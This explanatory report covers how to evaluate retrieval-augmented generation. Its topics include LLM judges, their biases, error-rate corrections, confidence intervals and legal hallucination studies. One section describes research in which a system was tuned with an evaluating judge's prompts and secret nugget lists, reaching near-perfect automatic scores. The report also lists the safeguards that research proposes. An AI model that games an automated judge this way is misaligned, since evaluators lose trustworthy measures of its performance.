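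| Article | Supported summary | Unsupported summary | Unsupported summary scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Germany is Berlin. | Berlin | Hamburg | 0.2% of cases |
| The capital of Germany is Hamburg. | Hamburg | Berlin | 3.1% of cases |

When the article contradicted what the model had learned in training, the judge was about 15 times as likely to score the wrong summary higher. The average gap between the two summaries' scores also narrowed. Still, the judge avoided this mistake in about 97% of cases with false articles.

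This weakness matters most for document collections that often depart from common knowledge, such as fiction, new laws or this year's prices. A judge model trained on the old law may accept an answer that ignores the new one. The 3.1% figure includes only pairs in which the wrong summary scored higher, so it doesn't show how many wrong summaries would have passed a cut-off.

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer models seem to do better on a related task. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models mark answers against a reference answer, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. The judges were told to follow the reference, so they should have passed any answer that matched the wrong one. The table gives each judge's accuracy on a set of science questions, with the wrong references drawn at random from other questions.

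| Judge | Original references | Wrong references |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The older judges mostly failed by rejecting answers that matched the reference. When Lee and colleagues instead chose wrong references that agreed with the judge's parametric knowledge, the drop nearly disappeared, which is good evidence that this knowledge was the cause.

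Changing the prompt helped only partly. A stronger instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's drop on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the weakness persists in more capable judges. Larger models in some families do show it, but GPT-5 lost less than three points in every comparison. Random replacements are also an extreme test. In one case, the reference answer to a question about the best goalkeeper named someone who does not play football. More plausible wrong answers caused smaller drops for most judges.

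*Task Matters* (2025) is more pessimistic about newer models. Agreement between GPT-4o's verdicts and people's was lower (a kappa of 0.79) than agreement among people (0.90), and some disagreements arose because the model relied on its stored knowledge over the text. The paper suggests that stronger models may make this worse, because GPT-5.2's answers worsened most when a text contradicted its stored knowledge. But that experiment tested GPT-5.2 on answering questions, and Lee and colleagues' results for GPT-5 as a judge suggest the opposite.

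*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček et al., 2026) tested judges released in 2026. Nine models turned data records about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. Some records were true, some had names or dates swapped, and some described invented people and places. The main judge, Kimi K3, rated each text from 1 to 5 on how faithfully it followed its record.

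On 648 texts that the researchers had also rated, Kimi's ratings were higher than theirs by 0.35 points when the record was true and by 0.16 when it had swapped facts, a slight bias toward texts based on true records. In the full experiment, Kimi rated texts from swapped records only 0.05 points lower than texts from true ones, a difference that this bias could explain. The difference was 0.18 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose ratings agreed less closely with the researchers'. If Kochelka and colleagues had used only DeepSeek, they might have concluded that the nine models were bad at writing up facts that conflicted with the models' own knowledge.

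The records covered obscure local facts that a judge may not have known, so the bias could be larger for well-known facts. Claude Opus 5 agreed with the researchers' ratings more closely than any other judge, but the researchers did not report its ratings separately for true and swapped records.

None of these later studies repeats Ramprasad and Wallace's test of summaries against altered articles. A team can run a small version of the test on its own judge. It would change some well-known facts in its documents, then have the judge score two answers for each change, one that repeats the altered fact and one that gives the true fact.

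### Systems that use the judge's methods

A metric can also mislead when the system under test uses the same method as the judge. Suppose an evaluator defined the relevant passages as the top ten results of a BM25 search. BM25 would then have perfect precision, whatever it returned. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues use this example in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) to explain circular evaluation, and they warn that LLM judges can cause the same problem less visibly.

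They demonstrated it with 60 retrieval runs from TREC 2024 and UMBRELA, a program that uses a language model to grade how relevant a passage is. They reordered each run's passages by UMBRELA's grades. This improved the runs according to human labels, so a developer would have good reason to do it. But when UMBRELA also scored the reordered runs, twelve of them had an nDCG above 0.95, while the same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels. Kendall's tau between the human and automatic rankings fell from 0.84 for the original runs to 0.63 for the reordered ones, and to 0.44 for the top 20.

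*Insider Knowledge* tests a similar problem in reports. It describes Crucible, a system that writes its own list of nuggets, finds sentences that cover them and assembles those sentences into a report with citations. A judge based on Llama 3.3 70B then checks whether the report covers nuggets that people wrote without a model's help and whether the citations support the sentences. The test used 19 requests.

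The researchers gave Crucible two kinds of inside information. One was the judge's own prompts, which Crucible used to discard sentences that the judge would reject. Discarding those with unsupported citations raised the citation score by 18 to 20%. The other was the assessors' list of nuggets, which replaced Crucible's own and raised the share of nuggets covered by 44 to 59%. With both, Crucible scored 0.97 to 0.99 on nugget coverage, citation support and two measures of how much relevant material the sentences contained.

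The near-perfect scores are an upper limit, because the researchers gave Crucible the exact list of nuggets, which a real system would have to predict. Crucible did predict some nuggets without help, such as how much a court ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson.

The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain was real. The researchers compared two reports on a single topic and could not agree on which had more relevant facts, though one found the citations in the filtered report more trustworthy.

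In one TREC 2025 task, filtering by citation raised the automatic citation score from 0.83 to 0.99, and the other variants with a filter all scored at least 0.97. In another, where people checked the citations, variants of the system scored from 0.59 to 0.80. The tasks differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but people found clear differences between variants, while the automatic scores for the filtered variants were nearly the same.

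*Insider Knowledge* proposes several safeguards:

- Keep the nuggets secret.
- Test systems on a platform that hides the evaluation from their developers.
- Judge with several different prompts.
- Reserve a language model for judging that no system under test has used.

Dietz and colleagues add a test of whether a secret list can be predicted. An evaluator asks a language model to predict the list, scores the systems against the predicted list, and checks whether the ranking changes. If the ranking stays the same, a competing system could also predict the list. They also suggest planting wrong labels among those that people review, to check whether the reviewers are still reading carefully.

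Other researchers cannot properly examine a judge if its prompt is secret. A hidden test platform is a reasonable compromise, since the organisers can publish everything once the test is over. In a company, the same people often build and evaluate the system, so they could reserve some questions and a second judge model for the final test.

### Answers from the judge's own model

LLM judges may prefer text from their own model, which is why FACTS Grounding used a panel of judges. Dietz and colleagues suggest also leaving out any judge related to the system being tested. A judge's preference for its own model is hard to measure, since that model's answers may deserve their higher scores.

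Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, avoided this problem by comparing different judges on the same answer. They took 300 questions with their passages and had a language model change one fact that the answer depended on. In one case, a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games became a 35% rise. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered from the altered passages and often repeated the false fact. The same three models then checked every answer against the original passages, without being told about the change.

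For each answer, Selvam and Ghosh compared the verdict of the model that wrote it with the average verdict of the other two. The results below cover the 275 questions whose alterations passed all the quality checks. A negative number means the model that wrote the answer reported errors less often than the other two did.

| Answers | Difference in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
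| Repeated the false fact | −0.5 | −2.7 to +1.7 |
| Avoided the false fact | −4.3 | −6.6 to −2.0 |

The first row shows no robust sign that judges broadly miss induced errors in their own model's answers, although a bias of two points would still fit the data. Individual judges differed from this average. Gemini caught 6.0 points more of the errors in its own answers than the other judges did, while GPT and Grok each caught nearly 4 points fewer in theirs. But Gemini was stricter with all the models' answers. For example, it caught 86% of the errors in GPT's answers, while GPT and Grok each caught 78%. These differences in strictness largely cancel out in the average because all three models judged all the answers.

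The second row is harder to interpret, because an answer could avoid the false fact and still contain another error. For example, one answer linked an accounting rule on leases to changes by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, although the passages attributed the rule to a different body. A reviewer examined 25 cases in which a judge had reported an error in an answer labelled as avoiding the false fact. In 22 of them, the judge had found a different, genuine error. Two of the answers had been mislabelled and did repeat the false fact, and one case was unclear.

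Selvam and Ghosh conclude that the 4.3-point gap comes from labels that covered only the planted error, not from leniency, but their review does not rule leniency out. If most of the extra errors the other judges report are real, the model that wrote the answer is missing real errors when it acts as judge. The reviewer found no missed errors in 31 cases where a judge had reported none, but 31 cases are too few to rule out a four-point gap. Reviewing the answers on which the judges disagreed would be a better check.

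The experiment also can't show whether the judges relied on the passages. The original passages presumably gave the true figure, so a judge could reject the 35% figure because it had memorized 48%. Ramprasad and Wallace's altered articles test for this because the source differs from what the model memorized.

*Insider Knowledge* and the Eval-Pair Matrix study are compatible because they measure different things. Every version of Crucible used the same Llama model as its judge, so a preference for text from its own model cannot easily explain why the versions with inside information scored higher. Selvam and Ghosh's three models generated their answers without any attempt to raise a judge's scores, so their result does not show whether a judge is reliable when a developer has tuned a system against it.

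General leniency in a judge can also look like a preference for one's own model. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* compares two models' answers using two judges, the small Claude model Haiku and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5. Sonnet found many more added claims in both models' answers, so Haiku had mostly been too lenient in general. The comparison's result also depended on the judge. Haiku's result was barely statistically significant, and both judges came from the same family, so a judge from another company would be a useful check.

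## Estimating error rates and comparing systems

A single score is seldom enough to locate the faulty part of a system, but retrieval, completeness and consistency scores together often are. In the table, retrieval is recall at the number of passages the generator receives, completeness is the share of vital nuggets that the answer includes, and consistency is the share of the answer's claims that the passages support. None of these scores has a natural pass mark, so "high" and "low" are relative to an earlier version of the system or to a competitor.

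| Retrieval | Completeness | Consistency | Most likely fault | What to change first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | High | The search misses the evidence, and the generator keeps to what it has. | Check that the collection contains the answers, then work on splitting and searching. |
| Low | High | Low | The generator answers from parametric knowledge. | Fix the search, so that readers can check the answers. |
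| Low | Low | Low | The search fails and the generator guesses. | Fix the search, then teach the generator to decline. |
| High | Low | High | The generator leaves out evidence or declines too often. | Count the refusals, then change the prompt. |
| High | High | Low | The generator adds details of its own. | Tell it to keep to the passages, or remove unsupported sentences. |
| High | Low | Low | The generator misreads the passages or loses the right one among many. | Pass on fewer passages or use a stronger generator. |

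If recall is low but the answers are complete and consistent, the relevance labels have probably missed some good passages. If all three scores are high and users still complain, the test questions may be too easy or the documents out of date.

The museum's retriever found both relevant passages, but the answer contains only two of the three vital nuggets, and the passages support only three of the answer's five claims. A developer should therefore start with the generator. When both the retriever and the generator need fixing, it makes sense to fix the retriever first, because the generator can't use evidence that wasn't retrieved.

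A developer can confirm the diagnosis by giving the generator the right passages for the questions it failed, as Choi and colleagues did with their shop data. An easier check is whether the retrieved text contained the answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) reports this check for pilot runs of a commercial product. In a third of the product's failures, the retrieved text contained the answer, but the product declined to answer or answered wrongly.

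### The true share of bad answers

The share of answers that a judge flags is not the share that are bad, because the judge misses some errors and flags some good answers. A team can correct for this once it has measured both rates on a validation sample. Suppose the judge flags 10% of a system's answers, catches 70% of bad ones and passes 95% of good ones. If b is the true share of bad answers, then

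0.70 × b + 0.05 × (1 − b) = 0.10

so b = 0.05/0.65 = 7.7%. For 1,000 answers, the numbers would be:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 54 | 23 | 77 |
| Good answers | 46 | 877 | 923 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 54% of the flagged answers are bad. An editor who read only those answers would spend nearly half the time on good ones and miss the 23 bad ones that weren't flagged.

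If s is the share of bad answers that the judge catches and c is the share of good answers that it passes, the general formula is

True share = (flagged share + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges. Without it, the share of answers this judge flags is too high when fewer than 14% are bad and too low when more are. For example, the judge would flag 24.5% of answers from a system with 30% bad answers. Uncorrected rates therefore understate the difference between good and bad systems.

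The corrected figure also needs an interval, because the team has only estimated s and c. Its standard error is approximately

√[p(1 − p)/n + b²s(1 − s)/m + (1 − b)²c(1 − c)/g] / (s + c − 1)

Here p is the flagged share of n judged answers, and the validation sample has m bad answers and g good ones. Suppose the team judged 1,000 answers and its validation sample has 100 of each kind. With the small-sample adjustments that Lee, Zeng and colleagues use, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 14%, so the 7.7% estimate is imprecise. Labelling another 300 good answers would narrow the interval to 3 to 12%. Labelling more good answers helps more than labelling more bad ones because most of the judged answers are good, so a small error in the judge's false-alarm rate has a large effect on the estimate.

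### Combining human and automatic labels

Prediction-powered inference is another way to correct a judge. It measures the judge's average error on a small labelled sample and subtracts that error from the judge's score on everything else. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this formula for an average:

Estimate = F − (f − h)

The estimated share of bad answers is F − (f − h), where F is the share of unlabelled answers the judge flags, f is the share of labelled answers it flags, and h is the share of labelled answers people marked as bad. Suppose people label 200 answers and mark 17 as bad (8.5%), while the judge flags 22 of them (11%). If the judge flags 10% of another 10,000 answers, the estimate is 0.10 − (0.11 − 0.085) = 0.075, or 7.5%.

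The 95% interval is

Estimate ± 1.96 × √(V₁/n + V₂/N)

where V₁ is the variance of the difference between the judge's and people's labels on the n labelled answers, and V₂ is the variance of the judge's labels on the N others. The interval is valid however bad the judge is, provided the labelled sample is random and not too small. A worse judge only makes it wider.

ARES, an automatic evaluation system for RAG, uses this method (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, *ARES*, 2023). A language model first writes questions and answers about the collection's passages, including deliberately wrong answers. ARES then trains three small judges on them. One scores the relevance of the passages, one the faithfulness of the answer, and one the relevance of the answer to the question. ARES corrects the judges' scores with at least 150 human-labelled examples.

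Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested the faithfulness scores on two sets of answers that people had already checked, using 200 labels for the correction in each.

| Answers | Judge's accuracy | Supported, according to people | Supported, according to ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 707 conversational replies | 62.5% | 45.8% | 47.8% |
| 510 news summaries | 84.0% | 85.9% | 83.5% |

The first judge was wrong more than a third of the time, yet the corrected score was off by only two points. However, 200 random human labels without any judge would typically be off by only about 3.5 points on the first set and 2.5 on the second, which makes the result less impressive.

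ARES also ranked real RAG systems well. Kendall's tau with the true ranking averaged 0.91 for the relevance of passages and 0.97 for the relevance of answers, both about 0.15 above RAGAS. The confidence intervals were 6 to 7 points wide. Saad-Falcon and colleagues did not test rankings by faithfulness. Judges trained on English questions failed on very different material, with tau falling to 0.33 in other languages and 0.28 on computer code.

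How much a judge helps depends on how common bad answers are. The next table applies the published variance formulas to the judge in the worked case, with 200 random answers labelled and 10,000 judged. The tuned version multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight between 0 and 1, so a poor judge counts for less.

| Method | Approximate 95% interval around 7.7% |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ± 3.7 points |
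| Correction formula | ± 5.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ± 3.7 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ± 3.0 points |

In this case the correction formula is worse than ignoring the judge, and plain prediction-powered inference is no better. Chen, Lu and colleagues (*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, 2026) proved that prediction-powered inference always has smaller variance than the correction formula in large samples, and that for yes-or-no labels the tuned version is the best possible. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two answers. No judge was accurate enough for their formula to beat a direct estimate from the same number of human labels.

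They still prefer the formula because it works when the labelled sample has a different share of bad answers from the rest. If a team deliberately chose a labelled sample in which half the answers were bad, prediction-powered inference with the same judge would put the true share at 22.5% instead of 7.7%, while the formula would still be right. Tuned prediction-powered inference is therefore the better choice when the labelled sample is random, and the formula is better when bad answers have been deliberately over-represented.

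### Comparing two systems

Two systems should answer the same questions, so that an evaluator can compare them question by question. Some questions are hard for both, and a paired comparison removes this shared difficulty from the noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as

√(variance of the differences / number of questions)

where each difference is one system's score on a question minus the other's.

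Suppose people check the answers of systems A and B to the same 400 questions. Both systems fail on 24 questions, A alone fails on 8, and B alone fails on 24, so A's error rate is 8% and B's is 12%. Treating the results as two separate samples gives a difference of 4 points with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 8.1, so B might be no worse. Pairing the results by question narrows the interval to between 1.3 and 6.7, which is fairly good evidence that A is better.

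Questions about the same document are not independent, because a document that the system handles badly can cause several wrong answers. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

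A generator can also answer the same question differently each time. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing systems, two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise. In one of Miller's examples, averaging two answers per question cuts the variance by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. Repeated answers can't cut it by more than two-thirds in that example, so any further reduction requires more questions.

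The bootstrap gives a confidence interval without a formula. A program draws 400 questions at random from the original 400, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference between the systems. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each draw must keep both systems' answers to a question together, and if several questions share a document, the program should draw documents instead of questions. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average, but it is useful when the score includes a correction for the judge's errors, because the program can also redraw the validation labels.

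Using the same validation labels to correct two systems' estimated error rates is risky, because the judge may reject good answers from one system more often. Suppose 7.7% of each system's answers are bad, but the judge passes 95% of A's good answers and only 90% of B's. If the team corrects both estimates with the judge's rates measured on A, it will estimate that 14.8% of B's answers are bad.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which such a correction made the comparison worse. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology exam questions, and Mistral Large judged whether each answer was right. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

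| Method | Gemma's lead in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction formula, shared labels | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction formula, separate labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers. The value of s + c − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one at chance, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction formula divides by this value, so a low value magnifies every other error. Only the last method got the sign of the difference right, and its interval still missed the true difference.

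Fiedler advises reporting s, c and s + c − 1 separately for each system, with intervals. If the values are low or differ clearly between systems, a team should weaken its conclusion rather than look for a method that gives a better result.

### Scoring refusals

Plain accuracy scores a wrong answer and a refusal both as 0, so guessing can raise a system's score but never lower it. Do Rosario and colleagues tested a scoring rule that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −4 for a wrong answer. If a system has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is p − 4(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 80%. A team can choose a different penalty based on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

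The researchers used 1,000 short factual questions and collected one web page for each. They found that the collection didn't contain the answers to 18 of the questions. They kept these to test whether a system declines when it should, and scored any answer to them −4 points, even a correct one. Three commercial RAG products received the same pages and answered every question three times. A panel of three models from different companies graded the answers.

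| System | Correct | Declined | Answered when the collection had no answer | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 98.1% | 0.793 |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 22.2% | 0.862 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 16.7% | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.4 without retrieval | 28.6% | 16.0% | Not scored | −1.933 |

Gemini ranks first by accuracy. With the penalty, it falls behind OpenAI, and if the penalty rises from 4 points to 9, it also falls behind CustomGPT.ai. When the three products answered, they were about equally accurate, at 97 to 98%.

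The change in ranking depends partly on the 18 special questions. Gemini answered them in 53 of 54 trials, and 33 of those answers were factually correct but lost 4 points each instead of gaining 1. Without this rule, OpenAI's lead over Gemini would shrink from 0.069 to about 0.024. The rule is reasonable for a company that wants answers only from its own files, but harsh for a user who just wants the answer. The lead of 0.069 narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

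Eighteen questions are too few to distinguish OpenAI from CustomGPT.ai, and repeating them three times adds little independent evidence. But Gemini's difference from both is too large to be due to chance.

CustomGPT.ai employs do Rosario and colleagues. Its product came third by points, and they released their logs so that others can check the results. The prompts for OpenAI's and Gemini's products also included an instruction to decline when the documents had no answer. CustomGPT.ai's prompt did not, although its product declined most often. When it declined questions that the documents did answer, its search had returned no sources in 89% of cases. Retrieving sources did not guarantee a right answer, however, since 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers to those questions and all of Gemini's came with retrieved sources.

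### Error rates in legal research

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools on more than 200 questions fixed in advance and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. They found that the tools hallucinated on 17 to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 without legal retrieval.

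Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately. Westlaw's tool answered 42% accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as Lexis+ AI or Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, once inventing a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. Ask Practical Law AI had a low hallucination rate across all questions, but more than 60% of its responses were incomplete, meaning that it declined to answer or gave no proper support. At least two in five of its complete answers contained a hallucination. A system that often fails to give complete answers can therefore have a low hallucination rate across all questions but a high rate among the answers people can use.

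With about 200 questions, an error rate of 17% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12 to 22%. The study is therefore good evidence that the tools made frequent errors, but its estimates are too imprecise to rank tools that differ by a few points. The companies may also have changed their tools since the study.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) evaluates eight research-built systems, which combine two retrievers with four generators, on 149 questions about the EU's data protection law and 168 about a national civil code in French. An answer counted as a hallucination if any of its claims lacked support or contradicted the evidence.

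| System | Data protection: bad claims | Data protection: bad answers | Civil code: bad claims | Civil code: bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search with GPT-5 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| Keyword search with Llama 3 8B | 4.6% | 29.5% | 17.9% | 45.8% |
| Vector search with Llama 3 8B | 9.5% | 48.3% | 11.2% | 32.1% |

Because GPT-5's answers on data protection contained about 18 claims each, errors in just 1.5% of claims affected a fifth of the answers. Comparing published error rates therefore requires first checking whether they count claims or answers.

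In the study by Das and colleagues, the Llama systems also had high error rates on 142 questions that a legal expert wrote separately, but the best system changed. On the civil code, keyword search with GPT-5 had errors in 33.8% of answers, up from 8.3%, while vector search with GPT-4 had errors in 8.5%. Das and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their findings hold for these questions too. Questions with a false premise were often difficult. One asked how the data protection law requires companies to submit assessments to a public registry, although the law has no such requirement.

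The study also reports rates for contradicted claims alone. Some of these exceed the rates for all bad claims, which should be impossible. For GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, the study reports contradictions in 16.6% of answers, twice the share with any error. The two rates must come from different checks, so the contradiction rates are weak evidence about the most serious errors.

The two studies can't show whether legal RAG improved between 2024 and 2026, because they tested different systems with different questions and definitions.

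### Why leaderboards disagree

Public leaderboards differ in the same ways, so the same model can have very different error rates on different leaderboards. Vectara's leaderboard has models summarize documents, and a trained detector checks the summaries. FACTS Grounding uses longer documents and more varied requests, and a response fails if it contains a single unsupported claim. HalluHard uses multi-turn conversations and checks whether the cited sources support what the model wrote, so it also tests the model's ability to find evidence. The most relevant leaderboard for a RAG team is the one whose task most resembles its own.

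Measured error rates also depend on the judge and its prompt. Brehme and colleagues point out that LLM judges have no standard prompt, which makes scores hard to compare across studies. Very low error rates are especially hard to interpret, because a judge that wrongly flags 5% of good answers would report a 5% error rate for a model that made no errors. A gap of one or two points between leading models may therefore reflect how their styles affect the judge's scoring.
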